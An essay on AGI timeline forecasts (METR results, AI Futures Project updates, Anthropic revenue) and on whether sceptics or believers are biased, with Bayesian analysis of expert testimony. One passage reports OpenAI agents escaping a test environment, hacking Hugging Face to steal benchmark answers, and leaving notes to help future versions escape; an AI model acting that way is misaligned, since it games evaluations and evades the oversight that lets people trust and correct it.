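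Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that the increase suggests work other than coding isn't a strict bottleneck. If it were, and engineers once spent half their time on it, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions, and a sceptic can reply that engineers may now try out many more ideas in code while finding good ones no more often.

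Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, so in this example AI labour accounts for a little under half of the speed-up. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below half.

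This matters more for how fast the feedback loop will run than for whether it exists. If the extra computing power accounted for half the progress, each further doubling of progress will need another large purchase of chips, and the loop will run no faster than companies can buy them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

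### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier during 2026. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had switched to METR's new tasks and that Kokotajlo now expected the time horizon to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

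The November update concerns a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team. Such an AI could run AI research by itself but might still be poor at law or medicine, so it need not be AGI. The group forecasts that it will probably arrive during 2027, assuming companies don't deliberately slow down. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

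Lifland and colleagues describe METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change. They calculate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is roughly what you get by attributing 80% of METR's speed-up to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways.

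| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in usefulness per point of test score | July or December 2027 |
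| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Much of that evidence comes from one company, some of it consists of employees' impressions, and METR's estimate rests partly on data that the forecasters can't see. The forecasters also haven't settled why their August model was so wrong. They were right to move their dates forward after such a surprise, but an unexplained failure is also a reason to be less confident in any new date and to give more probability to both earlier and much later ones.

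Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now also expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he already expected something like METR's result.

### The dispute over Anthropic's revenue

Some people who expect AGI soon think revenue is better evidence than any test, because customers judge for themselves whether a product is useful. Share prices are more plausibly a bubble than spending on a product people use every day. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to about $30 billion in spring 2026, a 300-fold increase in three years, or 6.7-fold a year.

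If that rate continued, revenue would reach $200 billion in spring 2027 and $9 trillion in 2029. During 2030 it would overtake the present output of the whole world, about $111 trillion a year. Critics conclude that the growth has to slow sharply, and that we can't tell from the graph whether AGI will arrive before it does. Almost any growing business gives absurd results if we extrapolate far enough, so such results aren't evidence that a company will invent AGI. For example, the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's grew from $2.68 billion in sales in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, and at that rate its sales would exceed the present output of the American economy in about sixty years.

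The believers' best reply is that revenue doesn't have to grow nearly that large to indicate AGI. By one rough estimate, the world's knowledge work is worth about $35 trillion a year, and AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it, so AI revenue of about $6 trillion a year might correspond to all knowledge work. Revenue of $1–3 trillion with strong growth would already be a strong sign of AGI. Unlike sandwich sales, AI revenue is evidence of cognitive ability, because AI companies earn more as their systems do more of people's work.

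The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly growth slows. In investors' data on fast-growing software companies, each doubling of revenue appears to cut the growth rate by a third to a half. If Anthropic followed this pattern from spring 2026, its revenue would be roughly $0.5–1 trillion a year by 2029, rather than $9 trillion. Anthropic's leaked projection for 2029 was about $150 billion, or five times its revenue in spring 2026. To choose between these figures, a forecaster has to judge what AI will be able to do by 2029, which is what the revenue trend was supposed to help predict.

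Even the acceleration in revenue is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate early in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

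I would not dismiss revenue altogether, though, even on the sceptics' terms.

Its growth is hard to reconcile with the view that AI products are mostly useless, and it pays for the chips needed for further progress. But profitable AI could still fall well short of AGI.

### Trends without an explanation

A more general objection is that we can't forecast from a trend unless we know what causes it. The physicist David Deutsch says that anyone who forecasts from a trend without a good explanation is saying "a wizard did it". The Economist once made the same point with a joke graph that extrapolated the date of the first 14-bladed razor.

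This goes too far, because an unexplained trend does justify a short forecast. If a trend has lasted *T* years and we have no idea whether we are near its beginning or its end, the chance that it lasts at least another *s* years is *T* / (*T* + *s*). For the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024, which is about three years old, that gives 75% for one more year, 60% for two and 38% for five. For the slower trend since 2019, the figures are about 89%, 80% and 62%. The rule is crude, and it gives too high a chance for any trend whose starting date someone chose after looking at the data. Still, it shows why an extrapolation to 2028 deserves much more trust than one to 2032.

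Beyond that, Deutsch's objection is sound, because different explanations of the same trend lead to opposite forecasts. One explanation of the rapid growth since 2024 is that developers were moving computing power into reinforcement learning. That shift can happen only once, so growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the budget. If AI is speeding up its own development, growth should accelerate. METR's assessment favours the second explanation, at least at Anthropic, but the decisive evidence is not public.

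METR finds that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. But a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first, so the fit doesn't show whether the trend will continue. Small changes in the data would also give very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

### How far the trends reach

The trends support a fairly definite forecast for the next year or two. If the time horizon keeps growing at any of METR's three rates, by May 2028 AI systems will have an 80% chance of completing well-specified software tasks that take people between a working week and nearly six months, depending on the rate. AI companies will probably use such systems for a growing share of their own research. A sceptic who expects AI to stay roughly where it is needs a specific reason to think the trends are about to end.

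Getting from there to AGI takes further assumptions. The most doubtful is that progress on tasks a program can check will carry over to work that depends on judgement, unwritten knowledge and other people. The trends alone don't show this, and METR's latest results give some reason to doubt it. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 must also assume that the feedback loop continues as chips, experiments and good ideas become scarcer. Someone who expects it in the 2030s can assume a weaker loop, but must also assume that progress will continue for longer than an unexplained trend can justify.

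An automated AI researcher would make the first assumption easier to accept, since it could work on whatever abilities AI still lacked. But AI research itself needs judgement about which questions to ask and which results to believe. METR's test-design task measures a small part of that judgement, and in November the models scored zero on it.

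## The charge that sceptics are reacting to hype

Believers in near-term AGI often explain other people's doubts psychologically. They say sceptics are tired of exaggerated claims, dislike the people who make them or find the prospect of AGI too frightening to consider, and so dismiss evidence they would otherwise accept. Sceptics explain the believers in much the same way. Each explanation probably fits some people, but there is very little evidence about how many.

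### What the accusers say

The best-known version comes from the technology journalist Casey Newton, in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps: those outside the industry, who mostly thought that AI was "fake and sucks", and those who built or studied it, who thought it was "real and dangerous". As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and surprising uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He feared that the first camp would see each new product as an attempt to keep a "grift" going, and would take "phony comfort" in the idea that AI was about to disappear.

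This combines two motives, a reaction against hype and wishful thinking. People who see every product as a swindle are judging it by its seller, while those who take comfort in AI's failures would want it to fail even if no company had ever exaggerated. Newton's evidence also has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, since a sceptic could accept all of it and still expect AGI in 2060.

Five years earlier, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had accused his own profession of "various forms of denial". He had heard some very weak arguments, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He was surprised that a major report from the AI100 organisation called superhuman robots probably impossible, and he found no argument or evidence in it for this claim. He suspected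 that the main reason was "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI research against perceived attacks.

Russell at least looked for an argument before he turned to a psychological explanation. But he offered no test of his suspicion, and in the same article he called it a "classic ad hominem argument" when Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that fear of the unknown drives people who worry about AI. Russell also wasn't arguing for an early date for AGI, and wrote that if we knew an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, we would start preparing at once.

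The accusation became more heated in 2026. In July some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Reuters then reported that an OpenAI agent had apparently left notes to help future versions of itself escape. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies Newton got when he posted on Bluesky about the notes. One user called the story a marketing pitch, another said AI systems have no intentions of their own, and a third said the model had learned from hacker stories in its training data. Newton considered all three replies "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

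In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) complained that many progressive critics were "reflexively dismissing" such reports as marketing. Futrelle added that nobody had clearly explained how Jacob Coxon could be advertising Anthropic by resigning and publicly condemning it. One possible explanation is Serazio's point that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman makes the charge against his own political side, writing that "the deniers are us." He thinks liberals now treat AI the way conservatives treated climate change, when they denied first that it was happening, then that people were causing it, and then that it would be very bad.

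"Denial" is a fair word for refusing to accept that the attack on Hugging Face happened, but not for expecting AGI to take a long time, because denialism means rejecting established facts and nobody has established when AGI will arrive. Mind Matters (2026) makes this kind of objection to the technologist Louis Rosenberg, who describes "AI denialism" as the first stage of society's grief at losing its "cognitive supremacy". Newton and Futrelle also rely heavily on social media posts. The posts are evidence that some people treat any news about AI as marketing, but not that researchers who expect AGI in several decades reached their view in the same way.

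### The sceptics' replies

The only sceptic Newton discussed at length was Gary Marcus, who replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had misrepresented him. Newton associated him with the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models are a passing fad. Marcus answered that he always says AGI will come, "just not soon", and that it will need new ideas, with language models as one tool among many. He also denied that scepticism was fun or comforting, saying that it had brought him ridicule from industry leaders and hate mail from their followers, and that sceptics spend much of their time documenting dangers. He argued that even a stupid AI can be dangerous, for example as a source of propaganda. He added that if there were even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the limits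 of language models, society should start preparing immediately.

His strongest reply is that he has publicly stated his views on neural networks since 1992. Irritation with the marketing of ChatGPT can't have caused a doubt that is thirty years older, but it might make him hold that doubt more firmly than he otherwise would.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and considers himself a sceptic, objected that Newton had mistaken one part of a movement for the whole. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, he sorts sceptics into eight groups and puts Marcus in a category of his own. The groups include cognitive scientists who doubt that bigger language models will produce AGI, critics of AI art, teachers, scholars of technology and power such as Emily Bender, and a "Princeton school" around Narayanan and Kapoor. He says only the "neo-Luddite" commentators, such as the journalist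 Ed Zitron, come close to thinking that AI is fake and sucks. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the newsletter Pivot to AI, both from that group.

Riley is a friend of Marcus and doesn't claim that the list is complete, but it shows a problem with the charge. Most of the people on it aren't forecasting AGI. A novelist who objects to machine-written fiction, or a teacher who worries that pupils will stop thinking for themselves, has no timeline that hype could distort. Others accept much of what Newton wanted them to. David Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, says that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

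### Five possible mechanisms

To test the charge, we need to know how hype would lead someone to predict a later date for AGI, and what we would expect to see if it did.

The simplest mechanism is that people overcorrect for exaggeration. If a company's announcement that AGI is close carries no information, it should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that AGI is near. A small drop could be reasonable if companies boast more when their research is going badly. For example, if the chance of such an announcement is 80% when AGI is near and 90% when it is far off, an estimate of 20% should fall to 18% (0.16 ÷ 0.88). To justify a fall to 5%, the announcement would have to be nearly five times as likely when AGI is far off as when it is near.

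We would therefore expect people who overcorrect to lower their estimates after loud announcements that contain no new information. Max Read describes something similar in *The AI backlash backlash*, where he says strong anti-AI sentiment came to match the hype on social media. But he also blames the backlash on useless products, which are some evidence about AI. An experiment could separate the reaction to hype from the response to evidence by giving randomly chosen readers the same facts about a new model, with or without its maker's boasts, and asking each for the probability of AGI by a given date. Newton, Futrelle and Read cite no experiment of this kind.

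Researchers may also give late dates for AGI because they are afraid of looking foolish, as their predecessors did before the AI winters. If so, we would expect them to give earlier dates anonymously than under their own names, and those who lived through the loss of funding to be more cautious than equally knowledgeable younger colleagues. Russell's explanation of the AI100 report is similar, though he thought its writers were protecting the field rather than themselves, and he did not compare public statements with private opinions. This fear has probably weakened now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a researcher can look as foolish for saying AGI will never arrive as for saying it will arrive soon.

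Many people dislike AI companies. In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, Stephen Diehl defends this as "well-earned distrust", though he admits that the backlash is sometimes overstated. If dislike drives people's timelines, they should predict later dates for AGI after a scandal that reveals nothing about AI's abilities, and they should find the same result more convincing from a university than from OpenAI.

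However, many people dislike AI companies without doubting AI. *VET* (Morris, 2026) classifies claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory (roughly, whether AI is good, whether it works and where it is heading), which can vary independently. Riley describes Bender's group as considering AI harmful but its power significant. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, accepts that companies exaggerate but argues that the dangers are real. So we can't infer when someone expects AGI from how they feel about AI companies.

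A professional stake in a rival method may also bias some sceptics. Yann LeCun and Marcus, for example, each favour one. Such a stake would lead people to underrate language models, but it should also lead them to overrate their own approach, and so to expect AGI fairly soon by another route. That fits LeCun, who thinks AGI is years away, but it does not explain well why anyone would expect to wait fifty years.

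Sceptics may also have formed their belief before they had a stake in it, because anyone who thinks that one method is a dead end has a good reason to work on another. To find out, someone would have to compare researchers' forecasts before and after they changed methods, which none of the accusers has done. Career incentives can also discourage scepticism. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* reports that some sceptics have suffered severe career consequences for resisting hype that their colleagues were eager to embrace.

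Finally, people may adopt the view of AI that their political or social group holds. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the intellectual left treats language models as producers of plausible word sequences (a "spicy autocomplete machine", in Cory Doctorow's phrase) and considers questions about AI's future abilities settled. It cites four publications that take this view, including The Nation. If group loyalty explains this, opinions about AGI should correlate with politics even among people with equal technical knowledge, and should change when the group's leading figures change theirs. Shared phrases are weaker evidence, because people persuaded by the same article would share them too.

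By September 2026, the left was visibly divided. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, The Nation published Futrelle, and Jacobin published both Phillips and Richard Seymour's attack on doomsaying. Either group loyalty is weaker than Transformer suggests, or some people are now following different leaders. A survey of the same people before and after the split could help distinguish these explanations.

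### Studies of why experts disagree

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied why informed people disagree about AI, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions) and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were researchers concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

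| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
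| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments and still disagreed. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously rather than because a sceptic had persuaded them. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best short-term tests in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

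The two sides mostly differed in how they reasoned about the future. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

The sceptics' stated reasons for long timelines don't sound like a reaction against hype. They said that dangerous AI would need fundamental breakthroughs and better robots, that technology takes longer to develop than people plan, and that users adopt it slowly. This is weak evidence, because few people would list irritation with hype among their reasons. The project's timing is slightly more informative, because GPT-4 had just come out and public excitement was growing. If excitement made sceptics more stubborn, most of them should have lowered their forecasts. Four did, but five raised theirs,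 which is only a hint without a comparison group.

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether social incentives, personality or motivated reasoning also played a part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody measured either trait. The sample was small, and the researchers chose participants for their disagreement about catastrophe, not about dates. These sceptics gave a 90% chance to something close to AGI by 2100, so we can learn little from them about people who think AGI is centuries away.

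Severin Field surveyed a broader group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The 111 AI experts who responded fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with different final goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

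Field's result suggests that many experts are sceptical because they have never come across the arguments, which is a simpler explanation than hype. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes the writer Richard Susskind, who often found that people who spoke unfavourably about ChatGPT had never used it. But doubt can also cause unfamiliarity, because people seldom study a danger they have already dismissed. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues recruited knew the arguments well and remained sceptical. Neither study tested whether exaggerated claims change anyone's timeline.

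### The same charge against believers

Sceptics reply that short timelines spread because members of a small community defer to one another, and because many of them are paid to believe that AGI is near. This argument appears in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* and the post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the threats of AGI to sitting through "a church service for someone else's faith". Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that people who warned that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity, even when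 they were nominally independent of those companies.

Deference matters because it makes a belief look better supported than it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, then hears five experts say that it is. If each expert has studied the question independently, and each opinion is good enough evidence to double the odds, the probability rises to 78%. If four of them are trusting the fifth, it should rise to only 18%. The same calculation applies to sceptics, such as five magazine writers who all took the phrase "spicy autocomplete" from one essay.

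Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence that each side defers to its own experts and largely ignores the other's. They asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would learn nothing from it. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. This pattern could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence. The project couldn't separate the two explanations.

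The concerned participants probably resemble the community that critics have in mind. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One sceptic complained that they spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly describes AI company insiders who spend their evenings and weekends discussing cures for cancer and the end of humanity with "similar AI obsessives".

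If salaries explain short timelines, people should give later dates once they leave an AI company. Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton both left and kept warning about AI. But people who resign over a danger are the most likely to believe in it sincerely, so they are poor evidence about the colleagues who stay. The incentive can also affect people outside the industry. Newton, for example, tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

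Insiders also have a better reason for their confidence than money or friends, because they use models the public hasn't seen. An AI company could test how much of their belief comes from that evidence by showing its unreleased models and internal data to outsiders with no stake in the answer and asking them for a forecast. METR's assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, came closest to this. But METR isn't entirely separate from the insiders' community. Futrelle reports that two researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September to work at METR. A panel of superforecasters with the same access would be a better test.

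## Whether the cause of a belief counts against it

Suppose Clara, an invented professor of computer science, says that AGI is decades away, and we somehow know that she says it because AI companies irritate her. Her motive doesn't show that AGI is probably nearer than she thinks, and it is irrelevant to any argument of hers that other people can check. But it does affect how far we should trust her when she simply gives a date.

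### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The writer C. S. Lewis met one form of it so often that he named it "Bulverism". A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how the opponent became so silly. In Lewis's story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anybody.

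Even if Mrs Bulver was right about why her husband held his belief about triangles, the belief was still true. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis advises checking the sum first and looking for psychological causes only after finding a mistake in it. He also says, in a line that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes. People on both sides of the AGI dispute do this when they say they have looked at the evidence while their opponents are frightened, annoyed or well paid.

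The advice works well for sums. It also works if Clara argues that language models can't master a profession because their weights are frozen, since anyone can examine that argument. But if she offers only a date and says it comes from thirty years in the field, her listeners have no argument to examine. They are relying on her judgment, so it matters how she came to believe what she says.

### When an origin undermines a belief

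In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane explains when a belief's origin counts against it and when it doesn't. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they are right, anyone who wants to reject those views still has to find flaws in Marx's reasons. But a person who chooses a belief by flipping a coin has no justification for it, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off track". A debunking argument needs two premises, that a particular process explains the belief and that this process is off track. It concludes that the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

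The first premise is harder to establish than accusers usually assume, because off-track factors play a part in the history of every belief. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. An accuser has to show that the off-track process fully explains the belief, with evidence playing no part. If irritation made Clara spend a month testing AI agents, and she then watched them fail, the irritation explains only why she tested them. The objection would also fail if her belief began in irritation but now rests on good reasons she found later, unless irritation also led her to pick those reasons. Neither Casey Newton nor David Futrelle showed that an off-track process fully explains any particular researcher's belief.

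Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but on its own it gives no reason to think the claim is false. Both sides of a dispute can be vulnerable to such arguments, in which case neither side's forecast is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Possible bias and probable bias

If every irrelevant influence made a belief irrational, we would have to give up nearly everything we believe. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to separate harmful influences from harmless ones. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements (roughly, those true by meaning alone and those true because of how the world is). Harvard students tended to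 reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

One response is that people with good evidence can ignore such discoveries and be thankful that their education led them to the truth. Vavova objects that this would also let people ignore the discovery that a hypnotist had planted their belief. She describes an imaginary experiment in which volunteers watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find the data compelling. Later they learn that half of them saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. A volunteer can't reasonably answer, "But the data *were* compelling, so I must have been in the other half." Somebody may have secretly manipulated the experimenter too, but she needn't worry about that because she has no evidence of it.

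Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must first prove they are reliable, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once.

By this standard, Clara can ignore someone who merely says she *might* be reacting to hype. But suppose a colleague shows her that she has repeatedly given later dates for AGI just after heavily promoted product launches, even when the launches contained no new information about AI. Clara now has good reason to think her forecast is too late, and she can't dismiss her colleague's evidence by saying that AGI really is far away. Because she knows the direction of her error, she should move her forecast earlier, towards the date that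 her evidence about AI alone would support.

The test also applies to people who believe AGI is near. A researcher who joined an AI company is in much the same position as Cohen if she would probably have expected AGI later after a career at a university. She should become less confident if she thinks the two places are equally good for learning about AGI. But if the company showed her unreleased models, she has an independent reason to think it is the better place to learn.

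### The thinker and the onlooker

Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has no bearing on the patient's illness, but he should still recheck the diagnosis. In another example, a man solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. Even if the drug didn't affect him and his reasoning was flawless, he should lose confidence in his answer. He has to set aside reasons that are in fact conclusive, because he can't trust himself to judge them.

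A friend who follows the same reasoning but drank no coffee can stay fully confident. Evidence of this kind often bears on one person's belief but not another's, even when both know the same facts.

This is why Clara's friends are half right. Evidence that she dislikes AI companies gives *her* a reason to recheck her argument. It gives readers who can follow the argument no reason to discount it, but readers who can't, and are relying on her word, should give her word less weight. Cross-examination in court works similarly. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) describe its main goal as defeating testimony with higher-order evidence. A lawyer who shows that a witness was drunk removes a reason for the jury to believe the events happened, without showing that they didn't.

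It is highly plausible that the person should lose some confidence, according to *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* (Bradley, 2025), but philosophers have had trouble stating a precise rule for how much. The listener's question is easier to answer, because ordinary probability theory covers it.

### How much a biased statement should change an estimate

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and then hears an expert say that it is decades away. How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely the expert was to say this in each case:

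odds after = odds before × P(statement | AGI by 2030) / P(statement | no AGI by 2030)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio well below 1 lowers the estimate a lot, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Speaker | Statement | Chance of the statement if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
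| Expert who follows the evidence well | "Decades away" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6% |
| Expert whose dislike of hype gets in the way | "Decades away" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 23% |
| Expert who only reacts to hype | "Decades away" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Head of an AI company | "Soon" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 31% |

In the first row, the two ways of hearing the statement have probabilities of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Their total is 0.52, and 0.03 is about 6% of that.

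The third expert's statement is worthless as evidence, so the estimate stays at 30%. People understandably feel that it should rise, because a listener who mistook Clara for the first kind of expert would have dropped to 6% and should return to 30% on learning that she is the third kind. That rise only corrects the earlier mistake, returning the listener to the estimate they would have had without hearing of Clara.

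In practice we rarely know which kind of expert we are listening to. If Clara is equally likely to be the first kind or the third, her chance of saying "decades away" is 0.35 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.65 if it doesn't, so the estimate falls to 19%. An unproven accusation of bias therefore reduces the weight of her testimony but doesn't eliminate it.

The company head would say "soon" almost regardless of the facts, so hearing it raises the estimate by only one percentage point. Hearing the company head say anything else would cut the estimate from 30% to 18%, because in the table the chance of such a statement is 0.05 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.1 if it doesn't.

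Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. (Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen more promising drugs to test.) An unfavourable report from a drug company therefore deserves special attention. For the same reason, Ege Erdil's move to an earlier date for AGI is more informative than another early date from someone who always gives early dates.

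In the 2007 LessWrong essay *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that faulty reasoning doesn't produce "antitrue" conclusions that we can negate to find the truth. In a later article, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, Yudkowsky gives the example of flying saucers. Many embarrassing people believe in them, but this is no evidence against aliens unless flying saucer cults would be less common if aliens existed.

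Clara's doubts would be evidence *for* near-term AGI if she were more likely to express them when AGI was near. This might happen if companies boasted more as they got closer and Clara reacted to the boasting. If the probability of her expressing doubts were 0.7 when AGI was near and 0.6 when it wasn't, her statement would raise a listener's estimate from 30% to 33%. But the listener can hear the boasting too, and once they have taken it into account, Clara's reaction to it adds no further evidence.

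### Many experts and one source

Experts who defer to one another add little to each other's evidence. Suppose ten experts are all of the second kind in the table, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, and all say that AGI is decades away. If their errors are independent, we multiply the odds by 5/7 ten times, and the estimate falls from 30% to 1.5%, so ten opinions that are each weak evidence together support confident scepticism. If all ten share one source and add nothing of their own, the estimate falls only to 23%.

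Goldman shows exactly when a second opinion adds something. Let *X* be the first expert's statement and *Y* the second's, and let "near" and "far" mean that AGI does or doesn't arrive by 2030. The likelihood ratio for both statements together is

[P(*X* | near) / P(*X* | far)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, near) / P(*Y* | *X*, far)]

The second bracket is the second expert's contribution. A guru's devoted follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the bracket equals 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

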